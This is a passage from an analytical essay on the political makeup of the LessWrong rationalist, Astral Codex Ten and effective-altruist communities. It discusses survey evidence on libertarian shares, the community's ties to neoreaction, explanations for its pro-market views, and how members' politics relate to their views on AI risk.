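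The gap between the two years is 8.8 points, with a range from just under 1 point to about 17. This is borderline evidence of a real difference between the two groups of respondents, even though the ranges for the individual years overlap. It does not show that anyone changed their politics, because neither group was a random sample.

Most people who took the survey in 2022 and 2023 said they had never taken one before, so each year's sample was largely new. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week, and nearly half the respondents had also taken the ACX survey. In 2023, about one in six had found the link on the chat service Discord. Advertising the survey in different places can therefore change the politics of the sample even if the community stays the same.

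The larger surveys have the same weakness. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* could confirm posting on LessWrong for only 519 of the 1,090 respondents, because many others had no points from other users' votes or skipped the question about them. A thousand volunteers give a small margin of error, but that margin accounts only for chance variation, not for the absence of lurkers who never saw the survey or regulars who did not bother to take it.

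Surveys that reach mostly committed members may overstate the libertarian share among all readers. A LessWrong user analysed 822 responses to one of the early surveys and found that people with stronger ties to the community were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis covered dozens of questions at once and the user judged the differences between political groups by eye. Committed members made up a larger share of respondents in the later surveys, where about 40% had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, compared with 28% in 2014. Yet the libertarian share in 2023 and 2024 was about the same as in 2014.

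### Blog readers, effective altruists and the American public

Alexander's own readers resemble LessWrong's but are slightly closer to the centre. In his *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), about 5,500 readers of Slate Star Codex averaged 4.55 on a ten-point scale from left to right, slightly left of the 5.5 midpoint. They strongly supported gay marriage (4.5 out of 5) and disliked Donald Trump (1.7). They moderately favoured looser immigration rules (3.5) and averaged almost exactly in the middle on the minimum wage (2.9).

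An average position on a single political scale describes libertarians poorly. Someone who wants low taxes, open borders and legal drugs might answer 3, 5 or 7 depending on which issue came to mind. The average of 4.55 could therefore reflect a large group of libertarians or many moderates.

Most of the blog's readers are also not rationalists in any strong sense. In the 2025 ACX survey, 12.7% said they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, 43.6% said "sorta", and 43.6% said no. A similar share, 11.9%, said they identified as effective altruists. An average across all readers therefore mostly reflects people on the edge of the community or outside it.

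But the blog has so many readers that this 12.7% came to 700 people, while only 120 respondents to LessWrong's own 2024 survey said without qualification that they belonged to the LessWrong community. The blog's data may therefore be better for studying committed rationalists, provided that researchers separate them from the other readers. They can do so because Alexander publishes most of the individual answers. According to *ACX Survey Results 2024*, about 5,500 of that year's 5,981 respondents agreed to share theirs.

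It is hard to find matching questions for comparing blog readers with the general public. Screwtape compared the 2025 blog survey with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* explains that one chart made readers seem less worried about AI than the public, but the public had been asked about losing jobs to AI and the readers about existential risk. Comparing political labels can mislead in the same way, especially when one survey offers "libertarian" as an answer and the other has only a scale from liberal to conservative.

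Effective altruists are clearly further left than rationalists. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents were left or centre-left, 11.9% were in the centre and 4.5% were on the right. Only 7.3% chose "libertarian", about a quarter of the share in that year's LessWrong survey. Part of the gap may arise because the EA Survey offers centre and centre-left options, which a moderate "liberaltarian" might choose, and the LessWrong survey offers neither. But even if all of the EA Survey's centrists had chosen "libertarian", the total would have been only about 19%.

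Rationalists and effective altruists share many members, but people who belong only to the first group appear to have quite different politics from people who belong only to the second. The difference matters because outsiders often speak of the two groups as one political bloc.

There is no equally close comparison with the American public. Pew Research Center (2026) used a survey from November 2025 to sort adults into nine groups by their political and cultural values, and placed most of them in a large, politically mixed centre. Those groups do not correspond to LessWrong's labels. In 2014, Pew found that 11% of American adults both said "libertarian" described them well and could identify its meaning. Libertarians are a little more than twice as common in LessWrong's recent surveys, but the comparison is rough because the polls are a decade apart and about half of LessWrong's respondents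 live outside the United States.

### Has the community moved to the right?

Some members of the rationalist community think it has become more libertarian. One participant in a LessWrong discussion said, with low confidence, that the typical rationalist could now be assumed to have libertarian sympathies, unlike before. Another replied that the typical rationalist already had strong libertarian sympathies ten years earlier. A third argued that a move from 15% to 20% over a decade could so easily happen by chance that it hardly needs explaining, and that anyone who explains it must also say why the effect was so small.

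The labels show little evidence of a rightward shift. About 51% of those who answered in 2009 chose a left-of-centre label (liberal, social democrat, socialist, green, communist or syndicalist), compared with 69% in 2014, 67% in 2023 and 64% in 2024. The clearest movement was to the left, during the site's first five years. The small decline since 2014 could be due to chance, and the form now offers more answers.

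The share of conservatives rose from 2.0% in 2023 to 5.0% in 2024, but their number rose only from 10 to 13, in a sample half the size. Their share was already 4.5% in 2014. The share of libertarians has not grown since 2014, apart from the doubtful 2022 result.

The policy questions give better evidence of a shift. Between 2014 and 2022, the average answers on taxes and the minimum wage each fell by about 0.4 points. With samples of that size, chance would rarely move either average by more than 0.2. Support for feminism also dropped, from 3.67 to 3.4. The share of libertarians was about eight percentage points higher in 2022, but that explains only part of these drops. Even if libertarians scored two points lower on taxes than everyone else, their larger share would have reduced the average by only 0.16.

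The difference between the two samples is therefore probably real, but the second consisted of just 163 volunteers. Screwtape asked different political questions in 2023 and 2024, so there is no later result to confirm the drop. Attitudes to immigration stayed the same, although a move to the right might be expected to change them.

Effective altruists have moved slightly towards the centre, and the evidence for this is stronger because some of the same people answered twice. Fewer respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were on the left than in earlier years, and more were in the centre or centre-left. The researchers checked whether left-wing members had been leaving and found little sign of it. Instead, a good number of people who chose "left" in 2022 chose "centre-left" in 2024. Of 292 people who were centre-left in 2022, 246 still were, 32 had moved to the centre, 7 had moved to the left and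 only three had become libertarians. These shifts were small, and attrition could still have affected who answered the second time.

A different explanation is that members' views stayed much the same while the subject of their arguments changed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted that rationalists' main contribution to the culture wars was, for a time, criticising "wokeness", and that this made them look more right-wing than they were. The surveys fit that account fairly well. In 2023 respondents were divided over whether "woke culture" had taken over academia and was suppressing dissent, with an average of 3.2 out of 5. They had also been lukewarm about social justice in 2014, when it scored 3.15. A mostly liberal community could easily have contained many critics of the campus left all along.

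Surveys of the community can't show whether its best-known figures' politics have changed. A few dozen writers, founders and investors account for much of what outsiders see, and even if all of them responded, they would have little effect on the overall results from a sample of several hundred.

### Neoreaction's reputation and its numbers

Neoreactionaries have been a tiny minority in every LessWrong survey that counted them, although they feature prominently in accounts of the site. They reject democracy and regard equality as a false ideal. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, began setting out the position in 2007. He proposed running a country like a company, with a chief executive who holds full power and answers to shareholders instead of voters. The British philosopher Nick Land developed these ideas in a 2012 essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", whose title became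 another name for the movement.

Rationalists and neoreactionaries had connections. Yarvin debated Hanson in 2010 about government by betting market. Michael Anissimov, a former media director of Yudkowsky's institute, started a neoreactionary blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong. Yudkowsky publicly disowned it. In 2013 Alexander wrote a long explanation of neoreactionary thought for readers who found it baffling, and then a much longer rebuttal, "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ". Critics have held the explanation against him, while others call the rebuttal the most thorough the movement received.

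In 2014, when interest in neoreaction was high, 29 of the 1,503 respondents (1.9%) chose "neoreactionary" from the longer list of labels, fewer than chose "futarchist". Later surveys offered the broader label "reactionary", which also covers people with no connection to Yarvin. Three people chose it in 2022, six in 2023 and three in 2024, between 1% and 2% each time. Reactionaries and communists were nearly tied as the identity that respondents in 2024 found hardest to empathise with.

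Some LessWrong users discussed the mismatch. One noted that both neoreactionaries and their opponents described the site as friendly to reaction. Another listed features that might give a liberal visitor that impression, including the large libertarian minority and the popularity of evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by natural selection. Neoreactionaries also had an obvious interest in claiming a well-known forum as their own.

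The critics have a stronger case on race. Several surveys asked for opinions of "human biodiversity", a term used mainly by people who believe that racial groups differ genetically in intelligence and other traits. The average rating was 2.93 out of 5 in 2014 and 2.9 in 2022, and in both years at least a quarter of respondents gave it a 4 or a 5. Some may have thought the term meant only that people vary, but it is unlikely that most did. In 2014 the people who rated it highly tended to be less favourable to feminism, immigration and higher taxes, as one would expect if they recognised it as a right-wing idea. Sympathy for this idea, a favourite of neoreactionaries, was thus far more common than support for neoreaction or its plans for government.

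A small group can also stand out on a site where most people only read. Just 102 respondents to the 2014 survey had ever posted in LessWrong's main section, so a few active neoreactionaries could have made a strong impression on anyone who judged the community by its arguments. The published totals do not show how many of the 29 neoreactionary respondents posted there.

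## Why are libertarian and pro-market views common among them?

About a quarter of LessWrong's survey respondents call themselves libertarian, more than twice the share among American adults. Many members who don't use the label also like markets and distrust officials. These two patterns may have different causes. People usually point to the community's founders, the kind of person who joins, the technology industry, the ideas members learn, or their habit of avoiding party politics.

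### An economist's blog

Robin Hanson's economics department at George Mason University is one of the most pro-market in the United States. Overcoming Bias, the blog he ran with Yudkowsky, had a few dozen authors, according to its *About* page. Patri Friedman, who promotes self-governing cities at sea, was an early contributor. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, who often praised him, argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, and in particular underrate markets. People who came to read about bias therefore often came across arguments for free trade as well.

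Libertarian organisations noticed the blog. A lecturer who taught logic to interns at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, heard about Yudkowsky from one of them and began recommending LessWrong in class. According to the profile *Robin Hanson* in Cato Unbound, the institute's online journal, Overcoming Bias had drawn 7.8 million visitors since 2006. Hanson wrote about libertarian subjects much less often than Caplan, and some libertarians probably found him through his better-known colleagues.

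Libertarians were most common among the earliest members, as we would expect if they came from the blog. They made up 45% of those who gave their politics in LessWrong's first survey, *Survey Results* (2009), when the average respondent had been reading the two sites for just over a year. In *2012 Survey Results*, 22.4% of respondents had been in the community since the Overcoming Bias days. A LessWrong user who broke down that year's answers found that 42% of this group were libertarians, compared with 30% of everyone who gave a political label.

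But leaving out the veterans lowers the libertarian share in 2012 only from 30% to about 27%. Most of that year's libertarians had arrived later, and libertarians still made up a quarter of respondents in 2023.

The founders could have influenced these newcomers' politics through their writing. Yudkowsky used his Overcoming Bias posts as the first content for LessWrong, according to a short history on the EA Forum. If those essays turned people into libertarians, those who had read more of them should have been more libertarian. The early analysis that linked libertarian views to stronger community ties allows a rough test. A closer look at the same responses showed that the link came almost entirely from how long people had been members. Neither how much of the Sequences they had read nor how many votes their comments had earned made a statistically significant difference. The blog therefore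 seems to have mostly attracted people who were already libertarian rather than converting its readers.

### Do libertarians have a type?

Most rationalists are men, most are atheists, and many write software. In *2011 Survey Results*, 89% of respondents were male, even after the share of women had tripled in two years. If people with these traits tend to be libertarians, the community would have many libertarians regardless of who founded it.

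*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) is the largest study of libertarian psychology. It used questionnaire answers collected on a research website, YourMorals.org, between 2007 and 2011 from 157,804 people raised in the United States. Of these, 11,994 (7.6%) described themselves as libertarian. The researchers warned that the sample was not representative. It was mostly liberal, and people usually found the site through publicity about psychology or by searching for words related to morality.

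They measured differences between the groups with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). They called a value below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large. The table compares libertarians with liberals, and a minus sign means libertarians scored lower.

| Measure | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on economic liberty | 2.56 | 2.65 | 2.40 |
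| Value placed on freedom of lifestyle | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Concern for people in trouble | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.76 |
| Identification with people all over the world | −0.84 | −0.78 | −0.71 |
| Interest in how systems work ("systemising") | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

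The table gives only limited support for the common claim that libertarians are unusually rational, which a newspaper article about the study echoed by describing their minds as "cold" and "calculating". Libertarians enjoyed systems more and solved more of the puzzles, averaging 2.06 right out of three against 1.73 for liberals. But 79.6% of the libertarians were men, compared with 50.6% of the liberals, and much of the difference in reasoning style disappears when men are compared with men. The gap in puzzle scores is no longer statistically significant within either sex. The differences in sympathy for other people are much larger and hardly depend on sex.

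LessWrong users discussed that article under the title *Inside the Cold, Calculating Mind of LessWrong?* They were puzzled that libertarians leaned slightly towards utilitarian answers, which judge an act by the good it does, yet also valued liberty for its own sake. One user suggested that the averages mixed two kinds of libertarian, roughly the deontologists and the consequentialists. Another pointed out that most people have no consistent moral theory, so the same person can easily hold both views.

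The sex ratio is the easiest part of the explanation to test. The totals in Iyer and colleagues imply that about 11% of the men and 3.4% of the women in their sample were libertarians. At those rates, a group that was 89% male would be about 10% libertarian, compared with 7.6% for the whole sample. Raising Pew's figure of 11% for American adults by the same proportion, roughly a third, gives about 15%. The shortage of women therefore explains some of the libertarian share on LessWrong but leaves much of it unexplained.

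A community of atheists will have few conservatives, because religious belief is one of the main things that separates American conservatives from everyone else. Libertarians on YourMorals.org cared as little as liberals did about moral "purity" (they averaged 1.35 and 1.37, while conservatives averaged 3.00). Atheism therefore leads to larger shares of both liberals and libertarians, but it gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

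Personality could in principle explain the gap. If both groups' scores on a trait follow bell curves of the same width, each extra standard deviation on that trait multiplies the ratio of libertarians to liberals by *e* to the power *d*, where *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. Among men, this multiplier is only about 1.25 for systemising but about 2.2 for low concern about people in trouble. A community of men who were one standard deviation less concerned than average would therefore have more than twice the normal ratio.

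It is doubtful that rationalists fit that description. LessWrong users set up their own group on YourMorals.org in 2011, and by 2015 they had scored lower than other visitors on agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Libertarians also score lower than liberals on all three. But many of the questionnaires were answered by fewer than ten members of the group, and its 2011 result for conscientiousness came from three people. The users also gave little weight to purity and tradition, which would be just as true of liberals. Eleven LessWrong users took a test of whether people accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion, and they were barely better than self-described liberals at rejecting bad arguments for liberal conclusions. The community's strong support for a basic income and open immigration is also hard to reconcile with a lack of sympathy for strangers.

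In the 2015 discussion of these scores, one user objected that most LessWrong members were on the left. Another replied that most libertarians might have a certain kind of mind while only a fraction of people with that kind of mind were libertarians. That seems right, and it means the study can show what libertarians are like but not how people who resemble them will vote.

### The politics of technology founders

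Since about half of LessWrong's respondents work in or study computing, their politics might simply be those of the technology industry. The best evidence about the industry's leaders comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017, they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives randomly sampled from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 (16%) responded, and the researchers analysed the responses from American citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. They also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public for comparison.

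The founders leaned heavily Democratic, with 75.2% having supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8% Donald Trump. Most also supported a tax-funded welfare state. About 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, 76% wanted higher taxes on people earning over $250,000, and 59% wanted the federal government to spend more on the poor.

On regulation, the founders held views similar to those of Republican donors. About 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, and 70% opposed regulating the ride company Uber as strictly as taxis. Given four combinations of policies, 60% of the founders chose light regulation of business together with taxes on the wealthy to fund social programmes, compared with 36% of Democrats in the public sample and 30% of millionaires.

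Broockman told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he was sure self-interest explained some of the founders' views. To see whether it explained all of them, the researchers asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% thought Uber was being fair and 96% thought the florists were, although founders had nothing to gain from higher flower prices. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists were being unfair.

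The researchers then surveyed students at Stanford University. 57% of computer science students chose the combination of light regulation and redistribution, compared with 39% of biology students. The students had not yet earned anything from a technology company, so the industry probably attracts people who already think this way, though the students may have been thinking of their future careers. Education, sex, age and income did not explain the founders' views on regulation.

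Rationalists show a weaker version of the same pattern. Like the founders, they preferred a basic income to a higher minimum wage, but they were less enthusiastic about taxes. The comparison is loose because few rationalists run companies.

The technology industry's politics do not explain why rationalists call themselves libertarian, though. Broockman and colleagues asked whether people would like a society in which government provided only defence and police, and 23.5% of technology founders agreed, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans. In pilot surveys, very few founders called themselves libertarians. If rationalists had taken their politics from the people who run technology companies, many more of them would be Democrats who dislike regulation, and fewer would call themselves libertarian.

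### Markets, drugs and the pandemic

Rationalists also learn to analyze institutions mainly with a method from economics, which is to ask what officials' jobs reward them for rather than whether they mean well. Suppose a drug would save a thousand lives a year, and a regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve it. Two thousand people die, but nobody can identify them, so no newspaper prints their names. If the regulator approves a drug that kills fifty people, there will be hearings and dismissals. Officials therefore have good reason to approve drugs too slowly. Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, has called the result an "invisible graveyard".

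Yudkowsky gave a real example in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). American hospitals used a drip to feed some infants who could not digest food, and the formula was based on soybean oil that could damage the liver. A fish-oil product already in use in Europe appeared to be safer, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve it until 2018. Yudkowsky put only part of the blame on the agency. He argued that doctors, hospitals, researchers and politicians each had too little to gain from fixing the problem, and he found similar failures in places with no regulator. His argument supports distrust of large institutions, including some private ones.

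There is a strong case for regulating drugs. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. If companies could sell drugs without proving that they worked, they would also have much less reason to pay for large trials, so doctors would know less about every drug. Even technology founders seem to find this case persuasive, since they were less likely to agree that regulation does more harm than good when the question named the pharmaceutical industry. Rationalists are therefore unlikely to have picked up their favourite complaint about government, which concerns drug regulation, from the technology industry.

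Yudkowsky also acknowledged that deregulation harms some people. When Hanson proposed shops that could sell products the government had banned, Yudkowsky replied in a 2007 essay that a poor and honest mother of five would one day buy a quack remedy there and die. He meant only to point out this harm, and was surprised that some readers took it as an argument for keeping the bans. His libertarian reasoning was consequentialist, and he wrote that a policy can be right on balance and still hurt people who did nothing to deserve it.

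The community had its own quarrel with regulators over prediction markets, which Hanson had promoted since his extropian days. A contract might pay a dollar if an event happens. If it sells for 70 cents, traders as a group think the chance is about 70%, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price. Hanson helped design such a market for the Pentagon, which cancelled it in July 2003 after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. American regulators restricted several later markets as gambling or unlicensed trading. People who regard these markets as a way to find the truth see such bans as suppressing knowledge.

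Many rationalists took Covid-19 seriously early, and they saw the US government's early response as proof of what they had been saying. In February 2020 the test kits that the Centers for Disease Control sent to laboratories were faulty, and FDA rules kept most laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. On 29 February the Surgeon General told Americans to stop buying masks, and five weeks later the government advised them to cover their faces. These rationalists wanted faster vaccine approval and trials that deliberately infected volunteers. But some government action succeeded, such as paying for vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Many effective altruists also supported lockdowns, which conflict sharply with libertarianism.

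The share of libertarians was the same in 2023 as in 2014, which suggests that the pandemic did not create many new ones. The lower support for taxes and the minimum wage in 2022 would fit a loss of faith in government, but nobody asked respondents the same questions in 2019. The safest reading is that events like these gave people who already distrusted agencies better examples to support their view.

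Consequentialism is an even weaker explanation for the label. In 2009, 94 of the 128 LessWrong respondents who described their moral theory were consequentialists, but the theory does not imply any particular politics. It can support redistribution, because a hundred dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, is firmly on the left. Whether a consequentialist becomes a libertarian depends on their beliefs about how well markets and governments work.

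### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

Yudkowsky published the essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" on Overcoming Bias in February 2007. He argued that people evolved in small bands where losing a political dispute could get them killed, so they still support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, because admitting that an ally is wrong feels like treason. He therefore advised writers who want to teach logic to avoid examples from current politics, which make half the audience angry and teach them nothing. He also asked writers to resist taking gratuitous shots at a party, but he did not propose a ban on political subjects.

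LessWrong users turned this advice into a strong custom. In the discussion of libertarian psychology, someone joked that if journalists could spot contradictions, they would be libertarians. Another user immediately asked whether this was one of the "good, solid digs" people were supposed to avoid, and the first user replied that he wasn't a libertarian.

The custom arguably helps libertarians. They have no large party to defend, so they lose little from a rule against party politics. They often argue in economic terms, about prices and incentives, and this can pass as technical, whereas an argument for joining a union or marching for a cause immediately sounds political. Someone who regards politics as a kind of madness may also well conclude that it should decide fewer things. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute drew much the same lesson in a 2012 newspaper column, using Yudkowsky's essay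 to argue that politics makes people worse.

One contributor to *Inside the Cold, Calculating Mind of LessWrong?* thought the community had a blind spot about politics. The user wrote that politics is also about alliances, negotiation and whether a group has a say when others decide its future. Someone who sees only tribal feeling in politics will miss why poorer people organise. This is probably the best objection to the custom, and it applies equally to the liberals and libertarians who follow it.

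The figures do not suggest that the custom had much effect on anyone's politics. It was well established between 2009 and 2014, when the libertarian share fell most. Discouraging political argument also discourages libertarians from recruiting.

Scott Alexander offered a cultural explanation in his September 2014 essay "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup". He divided Americans into a conservative "red tribe" and a liberal "blue tribe", which differ in their religion, food and sports as much as in their votes. He also described a smaller "grey tribe", which he regarded as an offshoot of the blue tribe, of libertarian-leaning atheists who read blogs, take Uber and get angry about the war on drugs. Near the end he admitted that he belonged to the grey tribe himself, so his criticism of the blue tribe was less self-critical than it had seemed.

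This helps explain why so many people with moderate views call themselves libertarian. Someone who grew up among liberals, agrees with them about abortion and gay marriage, and finds them tiresome on other subjects can use the label without joining the conservatives. This would also explain why so few of the libertarians in LessWrong's informal poll wanted a minimal state. But Alexander described a group of people with similar tastes without showing why those tastes go together, and his essay may have encouraged some readers to adopt the identity.

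### A dissenter at the centre

Alexander, the community's most widely read blogger, wrote one of its longest attacks on libertarianism, the "Non-Libertarian FAQ", also known as "Why I Hate Your Freedom". He originally posted it on an earlier website, then put it on Slate Star Codex in 2017. He aimed it at people who think government action is always wrong or always fails.

His best-known example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. If all thousand farms pollute, their waste wipes out each farm's earnings. If every farm installs a filter for $300 a month, each earns $700.

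Now suppose one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Every other owner has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they earn nothing again. A voluntary agreement does not solve the problem, because each owner does best by staying out while the rest sign. A rule that binds everyone leaves every owner $700 better off than if nobody filtered, including those who would have voted against it.

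A libertarian can answer that the lake is polluted because nobody owns it. A single owner would charge for pollution and keep the water clean, and Max More proposed much the same for the air. That works for a lake, but it is much harder to see who could own the atmosphere or how millions of people could bargain over it. Alexander also argued that consumers often lack the information to protect themselves and that some government programmes work well. He argued, too, that a consequentialist should treat rights as useful rules of thumb and make exceptions where following them does harm.

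When he reposted the FAQ, he wrote that it no longer fully reflected his views, although he did not think any of it was outright false. In between, in 2013, he had sketched a kind of left-libertarianism that would rely on markets and help the poor mainly with money. Economic reasoning led him away from strict libertarianism and then towards a position quite close to that of the technology founders, which illustrates how such reasoning works in this community. His path also makes it hard to believe that the libertarian share of the community persists because the leading writers advocate libertarianism.

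### Why effective altruists differ

Only about 7% of effective altruists call themselves libertarians, even though they resemble rationalists in many of the ways that might explain such views. Most lean towards consequentialism, and many work in technology. They have similar educations to rationalists. They tend to like the policies that economists like, such as carbon taxes, free trade, cash benefits and looser rules on building homes. They also dislike party politics, and often repeat Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways", which means working on questions that the two parties are not already fighting over.

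Consequentialism and the avoidance of party politics are both common among effective altruists but have not made them libertarians, which counts heavily against either as an explanation of the libertarian label. This also suggests that economic reasoning makes people favour markets without making them call themselves libertarian. An effective altruist and a rationalist may agree about rent control and the FDA but choose different political labels in a survey.

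Sex explains little of the almost fourfold difference in the share of libertarians between LessWrong and effective altruism. Roughly two-thirds of effective altruists are men. If men and women were libertarian at the rates found on YourMorals.org, a group with that sex ratio would be 8% or 9% libertarian, and a group as male as LessWrong was in 2011 would be about 10% libertarian.

The founders are a more likely explanation. Effective altruism grew up around Oxford philosophers influenced by Singer, and the rationalists around Overcoming Bias, an economist's blog. Each group attracted people who already liked what its founders wrote about. A visible libertarian minority that nobody treats as strange also gives other libertarians a reason to stay, which may be why their share of the rationalists has remained near a quarter long after Overcoming Bias readers became a small part of the membership.

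But the causes that effective altruists work on would produce the same pattern even without the founders' influence. A movement that asks people to give money to strangers abroad selects for sympathy with those strangers, and Iyer and colleagues found that libertarians score far below liberals on that kind of sympathy. LessWrong asks newcomers only to be interested in thinking clearly, so it has no such filter. On this account, the two groups differ because effective altruism is unusually unattractive to libertarians, not because the rationalists are unusually attractive to them. That could explain why libertarians are rarer among effective altruists than among American adults, but not why they are so much more common on LessWrong.

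## Do libertarians in these communities worry more or less about AI?

Nobody seems to have published good evidence either way. Surveys of rationalists ask about both politics and AI, but their organisers rarely report how the two sets of answers are related. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. How much respondents valued liberty was related to whether they wanted AI slowed down, but the published results don't show whether those who valued it more were more or less likely to want a slowdown.

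Worrying about AI is also different from wanting to slow it down. A libertarian may think extinction is likely but expect a government halt to make things worse, while someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may want a slowdown to protect jobs.

Either answer is easy to argue for before looking at the evidence. Libertarians may worry less because they trust unplanned progress, and because people who dislike a proposed solution have a motive to doubt the problem. Or they may worry more because they expect officials to fail, and so see less chance that anyone will prevent a disaster.

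### Blog readers and effective altruists

In Astral Codex Ten's 2025 reader survey, 43% of respondents were worried about existential risk from AI (17% extremely and 26% somewhat). Another 22% were neutral, 22% were not very worried and 13% were not worried at all, so 35% had little or no worry.

Totals like these could hide a large political gap in either direction. If a quarter of the readers were libertarians, as on LessWrong, the 43% could combine 28% of libertarians with 48% of everyone else, or 58% of libertarians with 38% of everyone else.

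There is no known breakdown of AI worry by political label for either ACX or LessWrong. Someone could probably make one for ACX from the individual answers that Alexander publishes. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, he removed some political questions that people might get into trouble for answering honestly, but he will probably send fuller data to anyone who explains why they need it.

LessWrong's 2016 survey came fairly close to answering this question. The organisers asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and 17% of respondents chose unfriendly AI, behind an engineered pandemic (22.5%) and nuclear war (20.6%). They also charted how each political group felt about issues such as abortion, but they didn't chart the disaster answers by political group.

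The evidence about effective altruists is slightly better. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* used regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same, to study which causes people favoured. Respondents who were not on the left or centre-left were 2.8 times less likely to prioritise climate change. The researchers listed only effects that roughly doubled the odds or more. The list included no political effect on AI risk, but it did include LessWrong membership, which multiplied the odds of making AI a top priority by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4).

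In 2019, belonging to LessWrong was more clearly associated with concern about AI than politics was. This is weak evidence about libertarians in particular, because the analysis grouped them with centrists and conservatives. A moderate political effect would also have been too small to appear on the list.

The contrast with climate change may reflect what governments were proposing in 2019, when they had many plans to tax or restrict carbon emissions and hardly any to restrict advanced AI. People who dislike regulation therefore had less reason to doubt the danger from AI. If so, a political gap in concern about AI could have opened since then, as legislators began to propose AI laws.

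More recent data do not show whether libertarians in these communities worry more or less about AI. Pedersen and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that 35% of respondents considered AI risks a top priority, but their main regressions did not include politics. They also found that people who prioritised AI tended to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. Libertarians may share that attitude, which would be a reason to expect them to worry more, but this is only a guess.

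### The survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, recruited almost all the respondents to its survey by posting on LessWrong in early 2024. It promised to donate $40 to an AI-safety organisation for each researcher who took part. When a reader of *Survey for alignment researchers!* asked who counted as an alignment researcher, the company encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond.

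The sample was therefore mixed. About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. At least one other respondent heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and wasn't sure they were an alignment researcher. The company donated $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the respondents earned no donation, either because they did not qualify or because they answered after the offer ended. One critic expected the sample to be junior and only loosely involved in the field. The company replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

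*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 55% of the alignment researchers surveyed were progressive to some extent and only four were conservative. The remaining two-fifths or so held various other views, many of them written in. In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, around 80% were progressive. The alignment researchers also valued liberty more than the effective altruists did, which fits the gap between rationalists and effective altruists in other surveys.

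More than 60% of the researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The statement combines two policies, so it is unclear how many wanted a complete halt. It also doesn't specify who would slow development, so it could appeal to people who hoped companies would agree among themselves to wait as well as to people who wanted a moratorium. Support varied with experience. A respondent who filtered the public data found that about 55% of those who had published a paper were in favour, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

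Berg and colleagues also tested whether personality and moral values could predict these answers. One scale measured "liberty", which they described as valuing individual freedom, resisting excessive government control and supporting the right to personal wealth. Scores roughly followed a bell curve, leaning slightly towards liberty. The liberty score was the most useful of all their scores for predicting a person's answer on the pause.

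They thought this made "a good deal of sense", presumably because one would expect people who value liberty to oppose a pause. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested that high liberty scores helped explain why so many alignment researchers didn't support PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development. Berg replied that most of the sample did support pausing or slowing it.

### What a random forest leaves out

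The prediction came from a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores, such as whether their liberty score is above 3.5. At each step, the computer picks the question that best separates supporters of a pause from the rest. The trees differ because the computer builds each one from a random selection of respondents and usually considers only some of the scores at each step. The forest's prediction is the one that most of its trees make.

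A score's importance is usually the amount by which questions about it improve the sorting, averaged over all the trees. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of supporters. For example, an invented group of 100 people, half of them supporters, has an impurity of 0.5. If a question about liberty splits them into two groups of 50, with 80% support in one and 20% in the other, each new group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the question reduces the impurity by 0.18.

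The reduction is 0.18 whether the people who value liberty are in the group with 80% support or the one with 20%, so importance doesn't show whether valuing liberty goes with more support or less. Importance could even be high if people at both ends of the liberty scale supported a pause and people in the middle opposed it.

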